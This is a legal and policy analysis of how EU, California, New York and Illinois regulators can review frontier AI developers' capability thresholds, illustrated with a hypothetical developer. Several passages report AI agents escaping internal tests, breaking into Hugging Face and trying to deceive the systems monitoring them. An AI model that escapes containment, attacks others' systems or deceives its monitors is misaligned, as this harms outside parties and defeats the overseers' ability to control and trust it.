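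In its safety and security questions, the AI Office asked about protecting models against physical, human and AI-related threats, about independent external evaluations, and about monitoring models once they are on the market. Neither Mondaq's list of the questions nor the public remarks of Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, mention thresholds. Virkkunen described questions about whether a company uses outside experts to test a very capable model and how it monitors the model afterwards, which are closer to adherence review.

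The AI Office may still have examined developers' thresholds without a formal request, because signatories of the Code already send it their frameworks and model reports. The answers on external evaluation could also give it reason to ask whether a model had crossed a threshold, for example if an outside evaluator found that the model was more capable than the developer had claimed.

The Commission is preparing to do its own testing. By mid-September it was building secure environments for examining the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cites the German technology site Heise. It will need them if it ever asks for model weights, because weights stolen from the Commission would be as dangerous as weights stolen from the developer. The Decoder reports that Regnier gave no specifics in May when a journalist asked how the Commission would secure its access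 to models.

### From questions towards proceedings

Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists in Lisbon that by early November every company had answered the August requests and the AI Office was analysing the replies. She also disclosed that the Office had sent further questions on 6 November, only to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, the Office asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices.

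Her account corrects a Euronews report, relayed in October by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), that the requests already sent to the two companies were about the summer's break-ins. It seems more likely that the August questions were general, though everyone had the incidents in mind, and that the AI Office did not ask specifically about them until November, almost four months after the attack on Hugging Face.

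Virkkunen's other remarks suggest that the AI Office relies heavily on the companies. She said OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes seemed not to know what their own agents were doing. A regulator in this position would struggle to notice that a developer had misjudged a test of a model's biological abilities, because such an error is much less conspicuous than a break-in.

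On 4 December, Newpost's *Bloomberg* (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Opening proceedings is the formal step towards a possible fine. By then, the Commission had announced no evaluation under Article 92, no requested measure or binding commitment under Article 93, and no fine under Article 101. It had questioned developers but had not publicly rejected or replaced any developer's threshold.

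Proceedings over the incidents could settle whether the Act covers internal testing, which also matters for thresholds. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these cases. The Act regulates companies that put models on the EU market, but the agents escaped during internal tests. The Commission can point out that companies must notify it of the most advanced models while still developing them, and Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. If the courts reject the Commission's view, it would still have power over a developer's thresholds for releasing a model, but might not have power over thresholds that limit development or internal use, such as OpenAI's Critical level.

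### Staff, and the example of the Digital Services Act

Christoph, writing in May 2026, judged the AI Office "significantly underresourced relative to its mandate" and called the unit that oversees models with systemic risk small. He cites a Pour Demain report that found the projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Digital Omnibus has since made the AI Office responsible for also supervising AI systems whose maker built the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

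Judging a threshold takes more expertise than most of these tasks. An official can check whether a company has published a summary of its training data just by looking for it, but to dispute a biological threshold, the AI Office needs people who understand laboratory work, can design a fair test and can defend the result against a company that knows its model far better. The scientific panel can help, but its experts are also supposed to advise on classifying models, devise evaluation methods and support national authorities. A small office will be tempted to concentrate on breaches it can prove from documents.

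The Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives some idea of the likely pace. The law's main duties for the largest platforms began to apply in August 2023. Christoph recounts that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but that none of these cases produced a fine in the first year. He thinks the early proceedings still made platforms take the law more seriously. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission has also used the law in a case involving AI, opening an investigation into X in January 2026 after manipulated sexual images made with X's Grok tool appeared on the platform.

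The AI Office has moved at a similar speed, sending formal requests in the first month, and may open proceedings in the fifth. Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive at the software company Veeam, expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year, Help Net Security reports. He may be right about documentation and copyright, where the Commission can order compliance directly. But it would have to complete an evaluation before issuing a corrective order on a threshold, unless it was prepared to restrict the model outright.

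The comparison with platforms also has limits. Christoph points out that the Digital Services Act team was larger and drew on years of experience in competition cases. Much of the conduct it investigated was also visible from outside, since anyone can open an account on X and see what the platform leaves online. An outsider with an ordinary account can't see whether an AI developer has set its biological threshold too high.

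## California: enforcing the developer's own framework

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, divides responsibility among three state bodies. None is a counterpart to the AI Office, and none has express power to reject a developer's threshold. The Attorney General can sue a company that breaks the act, the Office of Emergency Services receives reports, and the Department of Technology advises lawmakers on which companies the act should cover. The act took effect on 1 January 2026, seven months before the European Commission could enforce its own rules.

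### What the framework must describe

The main duties fall on a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations and that had, with its affiliates, over $500 million in revenue the previous year. It must write a framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the company "approaches" ten matters, and four of them bear directly on thresholds:

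- defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk
- applying safeguards on the basis of those assessments
- reviewing whether the safeguards are adequate when it decides to release a model or use it extensively in-house
- updating the framework, including what triggers an update

The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. It covers three ways a model could contribute: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; and evading the control of its developer or user. It excludes risks from information that people could get in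 a similar form from a source other than an AI model.

California's act therefore names the dangers but lets the company set the thresholds. It refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer". It doesn't require them to be "appropriate", as the EU's Code of Practice does, or to include a tier that the model hasn't yet reached. In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

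### What each body can do

Only the Attorney General can seek the civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A large frontier developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a "compliant document", makes a false or misleading statement that the act forbids, fails to report an incident, or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The last of these grounds writes adherence review into statute. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that private parties have no right to sue over noncompliance, although whistleblowers can sue over retaliation.

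A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the act treats as large, whereas the maximum fine in the EU is at least 3% of turnover. The total could be higher if a court found many violations, but the act doesn't specify how to count them. The act also doesn't authorise the Attorney General to test a model, order a change to a framework or block a release. Developers may redact their published frameworks to protect trade secrets or security. If they do, they must keep the full text for five years, but the act doesn't expressly entitle the Attorney General to see it.

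Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Large developers must also send the Office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. The Office must review the incident reports and may pass them to the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. The act doesn't expressly let the Office pass on the summaries, and it has no provision for the Office to object to their contents.

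By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether the Legislature should change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". These definitions determine which companies the act covers, but they do not set the level of danger at which a company should act.

The act also protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they tell the Attorney General about a breach of the act or about a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. An employee could therefore report a badly set threshold even if the company had broken no rule, and the Attorney General might learn of a danger without being able to punish the company under this act. Contractors lost this protection while the bill was in the Assembly, so outside testers don't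 have it.

### What the Legislature took out

In July 2025 the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, agreed to amendments from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that made the bill considerably stronger. By September he had given up much of that added strength.

| Subject | Bill with the July amendments | Enacted act |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds in the framework | Described "in specific detail", with the actions the developer will take at each one | How the developer "approaches" defining and assessing them |
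| A model reaching a threshold for the first time | Report to the Attorney General within 15 days | No such report |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Attorney General's rulemaking | Could redefine "large developer" | None; the Department of Technology makes recommendations |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services |
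| False or misleading statements | Forbidden | Forbidden unless made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million for repeated, knowing and dangerous violations | $1 million per violation |

The committee's September analysis attributes the narrowing to a wish "to address opposition concerns". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, two industry groups, opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless the author amended it further. They complained that a company could owe $1 million for a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations before paying anything. The final act includes neither that period nor the 30 days that the July version offered for correcting a first minor violation.

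The committee gave no separate reason for dropping the audits. In July it had argued for them strongly, comparing developers who assess themselves to students who grade their own exams. It had also acknowledged that qualified auditors were few, and had chosen the 2030 start to give the auditing market time to grow.

Neither the audits nor the rulemaking power would have let anyone reject a developer's threshold. Auditors would have checked whether a developer had followed its framework and whether the framework was clear enough to judge compliance. The Attorney General's rules could only have changed which companies the act covered. SB 1047, the bill vetoed in 2024, would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but SB 53 never included a similar prohibition.

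Of the provisions dropped from the July version of the bill, the duty to report the first time a model crosses a threshold would have been the most useful in the case of the hypothetical developer that moved its biological threshold from helping novices to helping experts. The developer's tests showed that its model had reached the old threshold while that threshold was still in force. Under the July version, the developer would have had to tell the Attorney General within 15 days, even if it then changed the threshold.

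### Possible ways round the limit

Under the enacted act, an Attorney General who wanted to challenge a threshold would have to do so indirectly. The wording on detail offers little help, because a court could see that lawmakers had replaced "in specific detail" with the looser "approaches", a change for which the trade associations thanked the bill's author. The Attorney General could probably still sue over a framework that omitted one of the ten matters, because it wouldn't be a "compliant document". The hypothetical developer's new framework covers all ten matters. It describes a threshold for help to experts and explains how the company tests for it.

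The duty to publish and justify a material change within 30 days of making it is also weak, because the act sets no standard for the justification and assigns nobody to review it. A company could probably satisfy the duty by explaining that it now considers help to experts the better measure of risk.

The Attorney General might have a better argument if the developer releases the model before it publishes the new framework, because the only public framework would then still require stronger safeguards. He could claim that the developer broke its published framework, and point out that courts must construe the act liberally. The developer would answer that a modification takes effect when the developer makes it, since the 30 days run from then. The developer's reading fits the text slightly better. But the framework must also describe how the developer revisits and updates it, and a developer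 that skipped its own procedure would be in breach on either reading.

The ban on false statements comes closest to a review of substance. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. If the hypothetical developer claimed to have moved the threshold because of new laboratory evidence, but its emails showed the real reason was the launch date, the Attorney General could sue over the justification. If the developer announced that the model posed no catastrophic risk, the Attorney General could use the developer's own test results to argue that this was untrue. A court would then have to consider how dangerous the model was, much as it would in an adequacy review.

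The exception protects a statement only if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. The developer could still argue that experts disagree about how much a chatbot helps an amateur, or that textbooks offer the same help.

A careful company can avoid the problem by being candid. Before or at release, a large frontier developer must publish summaries of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, and their results. The hypothetical developer might report that its model gives novices substantial help with known biological agents, that it has raised its threshold, and that it considers ordinary safeguards sufficient. If it believes all this on reasonable grounds, it has said nothing false, followed its current framework, and justified the change. The act then gives the Attorney General no ground to sue, even if he thinks the decision reckless.

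California's Attorney General would have a stronger case if the company had promised something substantive. OpenAI's commitment to keep its framework "state-of-the-art" is an example, if it forms part of the framework that California enforces. The act requires companies to describe how they approach industry best practices, but a company can meet that duty without promising to match them.

### Investigations and the suit against OpenAI

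Attorney General Rob Bonta began preparing to enforce the act before it took effect. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reported that he planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*, drawing on a Reuters interview, described a programme in his office for AI oversight, accountability and regulation.

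Attorney General Bonta's main action so far against a frontier developer over dangerous capabilities concerns the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In September 2026 he announced a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the department was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws, but doesn't name SB 53.

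Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that the company created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, and says there are 80 known incidents. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his claim that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Neither report mentions SB 53, nor does the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

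The remedies help to explain why Bonta would rely on older laws. The Associated Press reports that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. Under SB 53, he could seek only a capped penalty. SB 53 also leaves him free to use other laws, since its duties are cumulative and don't limit existing remedies.

SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack. Of the four kinds of critical safety incident, two require death or bodily injury and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models tried to deceive the systems monitoring them. That might fit the fourth kind, but he would still have to show the increase in risk.

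OpenAI has asked for a stricter act. In August, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security. It also wanted stronger protection against models getting round internal controls. These amendments would set modest minimum requirements by making certain safeguards compulsory, but they would not let the state review thresholds.

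Governor Gavin Newsom has signed an executive order on AI oversight. It calls for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. That research wouldn't change who decides when a model is dangerous enough to need such a safeguard.

### Anthropic's rewritten policy

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, less than two months after the act took effect. Semafor reported that the company dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors. This is a larger change than moving one threshold, because it affects what the company will do when a model crosses any threshold.

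The act probably gave the Attorney General little power over Anthropic's decision to drop the pledge. If the pledge appeared only in the voluntary policy, and not in Anthropic's separate framework for California, dropping it didn't modify the document that the state enforces. He could try to argue that the voluntary policy is also a "frontier AI framework", because the act defines one by its function, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for handling catastrophic risks, whatever its title. Even if a court agreed, Anthropic would only have had to publish the new text with a justification within 30 days.

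The ban on false statements applies to voluntary documents because it covers anything a developer says about its management of catastrophic risk. A company that kept advertising a pledge to pause after privately abandoning it would be taking a serious legal risk. But Anthropic changed its pledge openly, and a sincere promise doesn't become a false statement when a company later withdraws it. The California Department of Justice's October announcement, which lists several of Bonta's actions on AI since 2025, doesn't mention Anthropic's change.

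### SB 53 as a federal standard

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom presented the act as a blueprint for other states when he signed it. OpenAI has suggested that state laws could lead to a national standard. There is a reasonable case for a federal version. Anthropic told the Assembly committee that AI safety is ideally a federal matter, and that without the bill's transparency requirements developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes to compete. A federal act would also spare companies from following different rules in each state.

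But Anthropic's rewrite suggests that disclosure doesn't remove the incentive to cut back. SB 53 mainly makes it harder to do so in secret. Anthropic also praised SB 53 for applying the principle of "trust but verify", although the bill no longer included the independent audits that would have provided much of the verification. If Congress copied the act as it stands, federal officials could punish a broken promise with a fine too small to matter much to a large developer, but they would have no say over what developers promise.

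The effect of a federal version of SB 53 would depend on whether it displaced state law. As a state act, SB 53 sets a minimum. Bonta can add claims under older laws, as he has against OpenAI, and other states can pass stricter rules. A federal act that overrode state rules on frontier AI could make that minimum the most that any American authority could demand and, depending on its wording, might also rule out suits like Bonta's. The danger is realistic, since President Trump has signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws and Bonta has already opposed three federal attempts to prevent state regulation. A federal act that left stricter state laws in place would be much easier to defend, because it would extend California's disclosure duties nationwide without taking power from the states.

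## New York: the Attorney General and a new office with rulemaking power

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes most of its wording from California's SB 53, but also creates a state office that can make rules for frontier developers. If those rules can cover what a framework contains, New York could set minimum standards for thresholds without passing another law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it was not yet enforceable in early December 2026.

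The Legislature had first passed a stricter bill in June 2025. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole text with California's and legislators then won back some additions. She signed the bill on 19 December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

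### What New York added to California's text

The amended act (New York State Senate, Senate Bill 8828, 2026) defines a large frontier developer as California does. Companies that only use or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

Section 1421 lets developers set their own thresholds. A framework must cover the same ten matters as in California, including the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk. New York's wording is a little stricter: the developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each matter, while California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them. A New York court could give that difference some weight, but a developer can describe a threshold in detail and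 still set it too high.

Under section 1427, the Attorney General can sue on the same four grounds as in California, including failure to follow the framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The reporting duties are stronger than California's. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and members of the public can report incidents too. Large developers must also send the new office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless the office agrees to another schedule. The office may pass these summaries to other authorities, and must consider sending them to the Attorney General, who decides whether to sue. But the act has no whistleblower protections of its own.

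The act contains no general duty or power to evaluate a developer's models or thresholds. Under it, large frontier developers "shall be assessed" for their shares of the new office's running costs. *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, published by Governor Hochul's office when she signed the bill, announced that the new office would "assess large frontier developers", which a reader might take to mean that officials will evaluate the companies' safety.

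### A filing requirement that resembles a licence

Section 1428 bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The act doesn't let the office reject a statement because it considers a model dangerous. The statement identifies the company, its addresses, its main owners and the people who receive official inquiries. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership or the reported information changes.

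After notice and a hearing, the office can charge a developer $1,000 for each day that its statement is missing or contains uncorrected false information. A full year of these penalties totals $365,000, less than 0.1% of revenue for the smallest company the act treats as large. The Attorney General might be able to seek more by arguing that a developer without a statement has failed to "transmit" a required document. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state may take enforcement action against companies that don't register, but a spokesperson declined to explain how.

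The section gives the office one possible way to monitor thresholds, because a disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the office". If the office required developers to list their thresholds, a developer that changed one would have to renew its statement, and would break the law by operating without doing so. But the items the section lists all concern who the company is and who owns it, so a court could reasonably decide that the office may require only information of that kind.

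### How far the office's rules could go

Section 1429 authorises the office to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". It also allows the office to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if it determines that they would facilitate safety and transparency. One example the section gives is a requirement to send frameworks to the office, which the act itself doesn't impose.

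On a narrow reading, the office can make rules only about reporting, publication and procedure. Section 1421 lets developers choose their thresholds, so a rule that set thresholds for them would change that arrangement rather than implement it. The second sentence also suggests that the first has limits. If the office could already dictate what a framework contains, the Legislature would have had little need to say that the office may request a copy.

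Another provision supports the narrow reading. The office may accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of New York's only if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent and intended to address catastrophic risk. It would be odd for lawmakers to set conditions on that fairly technical choice but none on a decision about how dangerous a model may be.

The case for a broader reading starts with the second sentence, which uses the word "safety" twice alongside "transparency" and gives examples that are expressly not exhaustive. In the act's findings, lawmakers complain that some developers don't provide enough information for "protection of the public", and call for them to take due care in proportion to foreseeable risks. The office could present a minimum threshold as a definition of due care. It could add that legislators negotiated for terms beyond California's,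 and presumably wanted the office to do more than design forms.

The narrow reading seems better on the central question of who sets the level of a threshold. The office may require reports for the purpose of "safety", but reading that as a power to set safety standards is a stretch. However, the act doesn't define "in detail", so the office has a good argument that it may specify what a developer must explain about its thresholds. The table applies this to the hypothetical developer that replaced its threshold for novices with one for experts.

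| Possible rule | Would section 1429 allow it? | Effect on the hypothetical developer |
|---|---|---|
| Send the office every framework and every change to it | Yes, the section mentions sending frameworks | Officials see the new threshold, perhaps before the launch |
| Report any model that reaches a threshold, with the test results | Probably, as an additional reporting requirement | Officials learn that the model reached the old threshold |
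| Explain why the framework has no lower threshold for a listed danger | Arguably, as part of describing thresholds "in detail" | The developer must defend dropping the threshold for novices |
| Include a threshold no higher than helping novices with known agents | Only on the broad reading | The new framework breaks the rule |

With the second rule, New York's office could require developers to report when a model first reaches a threshold, without new legislation. California's lawmakers removed this duty from SB 53.

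### What makes a framework compliant

According to the law firm Davis Polk, the office enforces certain provisions of the act and the Attorney General enforces others. The office's own penalties cover disclosure statements and unpaid costs. Only the Attorney General can seek a penalty for a deficient framework, and she must show that the developer failed to publish or transmit a "compliant document".

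On a formal reading, a framework is compliant if it describes all ten matters in the necessary detail. The same phrase covers every document the act requires, including transparency reports that list a model's release date and languages. For most of these documents, compliance can only mean being complete and on time.

The act defines a framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so the Attorney General could argue for a more demanding test, under which a framework must also be capable of doing those things. One of those risks is that a model gives "expert-level assistance" in making a biological weapon, whoever receives it. The hypothetical developer's new threshold counts only help to experts, so it would miss a model that gave a novice expert-level help. On this argument, the developer has left out the kind of threshold that section 1421 describes.

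The developer would reply that section 1421 refers to thresholds that the developer uses, and doesn't require those thresholds to catch every dangerous model. That reply is probably good enough, at least while the office has made no rules. A valid rule on the contents of frameworks would help the Attorney General a lot, because she could compare the framework with the rule instead of debating what a framework is for. The office would in turn depend on her to enforce the rule, because it can't itself impose a penalty for a framework that breaks it.

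Without a rule, rewriting the threshold would probably work in New York for the same reasons as in California. The Attorney General might learn of the danger from a risk summary if the developer had already used the model internally, but the developer could easily launch the model before the next summary was due. The office could also question the company's registered contact, but the act makes that person responsible for "receiving inquiries" and doesn't expressly oblige anyone to answer them.

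### The stricter version of June 2025

The bill that the Legislature passed in June 2025 set its own standard for danger. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, a large developer had to test each frontier model before deployment to determine whether it created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through serious crimes that a model committed without meaningful human intervention. The bill also appears to have prohibited developers from deploying a model if doing so would create such a risk.

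Developers still wrote their own safety protocols under the June version, but with less freedom. A second Mondaq article under the same main title explains that a protocol had to specify "reasonable protections and procedures" for reducing the risk, and state its requirements specifically enough that a reader could easily tell whether the developer had followed them. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* says developers had to make unredacted protocols available to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division. The amended act requires developers only to keep the redacted material for five years.

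If the prohibition had survived, the hypothetical developer would have gained much less by rewriting its threshold. The Attorney General could have relied on the tests showing that the model helped novices, regardless of what the developer had written about experts in its framework. The old threshold could also have been used against the developer, because it showed that the developer itself had thought such a model needed stronger safeguards a few weeks earlier.

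She would still have had a difficult case. The bill didn't quantify an unreasonable risk, so a court would have had to decide how likely a catastrophe had to be for the risk to count as unreasonable, using disputed evidence and before any catastrophe had happened. Developers could fairly complain that they wouldn't know the standard until a judge ruled. Hochul also had a reason to prefer California's text, which she said created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states".

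The amendment created New York's rulemaking office. The act now also covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, half the earlier number, and counts a model's escape from human control as a separate source of catastrophic risk. But the state gave up its best means of reviewing adequacy. A developer's lawyers would have had to ask whether a release was reasonably safe under the June version, while under the amended act they can mostly ask only whether it matches the company's framework.

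The repeal also weakens the broad reading of section 1429. Lawmakers had just removed a prohibition on unreasonably dangerous releases, and a court would be reluctant to find that they meant to let an office restore it by rule.

### Preparing for January 2027

The office will be called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. Governor Hochul's office described it as a central body for digital safety that would begin with frontier developers (*In the Finger Lakes Region, Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium*, July 2026). DIGIT is part of the Department of Financial Services, which mainly supervises banks and insurers.

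DIGIT got its first full-time employee in September. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reports that Marc Gilman, previously head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake, became deputy director in charge of the act. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* adds that department staff with experience in cybersecurity and AI were already working on the act and that more full-time staff would follow. The Ukrainian financial site Finance.ua puts the budget at $10.4 million, for computer systems and a compliance team, and notes that the state hadn't said how large the office would eventually be.

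A compliance lawyer is a sensible first hire for an office that must register companies and receive reports. To write a defensible rule on biological thresholds, DIGIT would also need scientific staff, as the AI Office does.

The state opened its registration portal in November, and large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by 1 January. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide written after the portal opened, says the department has issued guidance asking for risk summaries within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The guide describes no draft rules under section 1429. DIGIT may well wait to see the first filings before it decides what else to require. In 2028, it must publish its first annual report, including any changes it recommends to the act.

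In September, Attorney General Letitia James's office publicised a portal where technology workers can report dangerous and potentially illegal AI development, Spangler reports. The portal may partly make up for the RAISE Act's lack of whistleblower provisions, because an employee could use it to tell her why a company had moved a threshold. On 17 November she announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit called ASSET. Only the Attorney General can sue a developer under the act for departing from its framework, so the unit could matter a good deal.

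### The research centre at Binghamton

The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research could independently assess developers' thresholds, but it has no power to enforce its conclusions. Governor Hochul founded the center in January 2026 at Binghamton University, a public university. According to Governor Hochul's office (2026), its funding came from a $30 million gift, led by the Bloomberg co-founder Tom Secunda, and a $25 million state investment.

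The centre's testing programme followed on 10 November. Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026), which quotes a Politico report, says more than 80 researchers will contribute, led by Jeannette Wing of Columbia University and Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech. The researchers will examine whether AI systems are secure and whether people can manipulate or get dangerous results from them, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*.

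Press reports disagree about whether the centre will also review frameworks. The Paypers reports that the centre will work with DIGIT to review the frameworks that companies submit, and Telecompaper's *New AI safety research centre launched in New York State* also mentions evaluating frameworks. Politico reports only that Hochul's office "hopes" the researchers will scrutinise them. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* says the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (Spangler, 2026) summarises the governor's announcement and lists testing, research and training, but not framework review.

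These accounts can be reconciled. Large developers must publish their frameworks, so the researchers can review them even if they see nothing confidential. "Submitted" may loosely mean "published", because the act doesn't yet require anyone to send DIGIT a framework. The reports don't make clear whether DIGIT has formally asked the centre to review frameworks or whether the researchers will see redacted passages. The act gives the centre no role in enforcement and no right to documents or models.

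That limits what the researchers could learn about the rewritten threshold. They could read both versions of the framework and criticise the change, which would amount to an adequacy review without legal force. They could also test the model after its release, but unless the developer cooperated, they would have to test it with its refusals on. Their findings could still help DIGIT draft rules, or help James if a developer had made misleading claims about its model.

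Hochul has suggested that the state may want further powers. In September she said it could investigate safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI. *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI* (Edwards, 2026) connects this idea with California's lead. Hochul has also promised to explore ways to build on the RAISE Act. DIGIT could probably require developers to report whether they have a kill switch, but it could make them install one only under the broad reading of section 1429, so she would be safer asking the Legislature for a new law.

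## Review by independent auditors in Illinois and California

Instead of examining developers' frameworks itself, a state can require developers to hire independent auditors to do it. Illinois did this in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to mandate independent audits of frontier developers. California passed two laws about AI auditors in September, but neither requires a developer to hire one.

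### The audit that Illinois requires

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes most of its text from California's SB 53. Under both, a developer's framework must cover the same ten matters, and the developer chooses its own thresholds. The main addition in SB 315 is a required yearly audit of every large frontier developer, which California's lawmakers had dropped from SB 53.

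The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Illinois will also first require a framework on 1 January 2028, so an auditor hired that month would have very little conduct to examine. The act also sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

The developer chooses the auditor and pays for the work. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But no state official approves the choice, and the act doesn't define a financial interest, so it's unclear whether a firm that also earns consulting fees from the developer would qualify. A developer could also replace an auditor whose report it disliked.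 In the press report *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that supported the bill, said many people expected developers to turn to the four big accounting firms.

The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. The act doesn't mention access to the model itself, although an auditor could argue that it needs access to confirm, for example, that a promised filter is switched on.

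The auditor must state in the report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The drafters evidently thought officials might obtain one, because they exempted unredacted reports and auditors' working papers in the state's possession from public records requests.

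An adverse finding has no automatic consequence. The Attorney General can use it as a lead, but must still sue and prove a violation, such as a failure to follow the framework. The maximum penalties are the same as New York's, and they also apply to a developer that skips the audit. The developer doesn't have to adopt the auditor's recommendations. Under the act, neither the Attorney General nor the agency can order a change to the framework or stop a release, and the agency has no general rulemaking power like that of New York's new office. The agency can recommend amendments to the act in its annual report, first due by 1 January 2029.

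### Whether the auditor may judge a threshold

The Illinois auditor checks a developer's "compliance with the requirements of this Section". The section requires the developer to write, publish and follow a framework, but sets no standard for how low its thresholds must be. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, likewise says that the audit doesn't evaluate a model's capability or the adequacy of its safeguards. Akerman, a law firm, compares the Illinois act to securities law, which requires companies to disclose information and leaves buyers to judge it.

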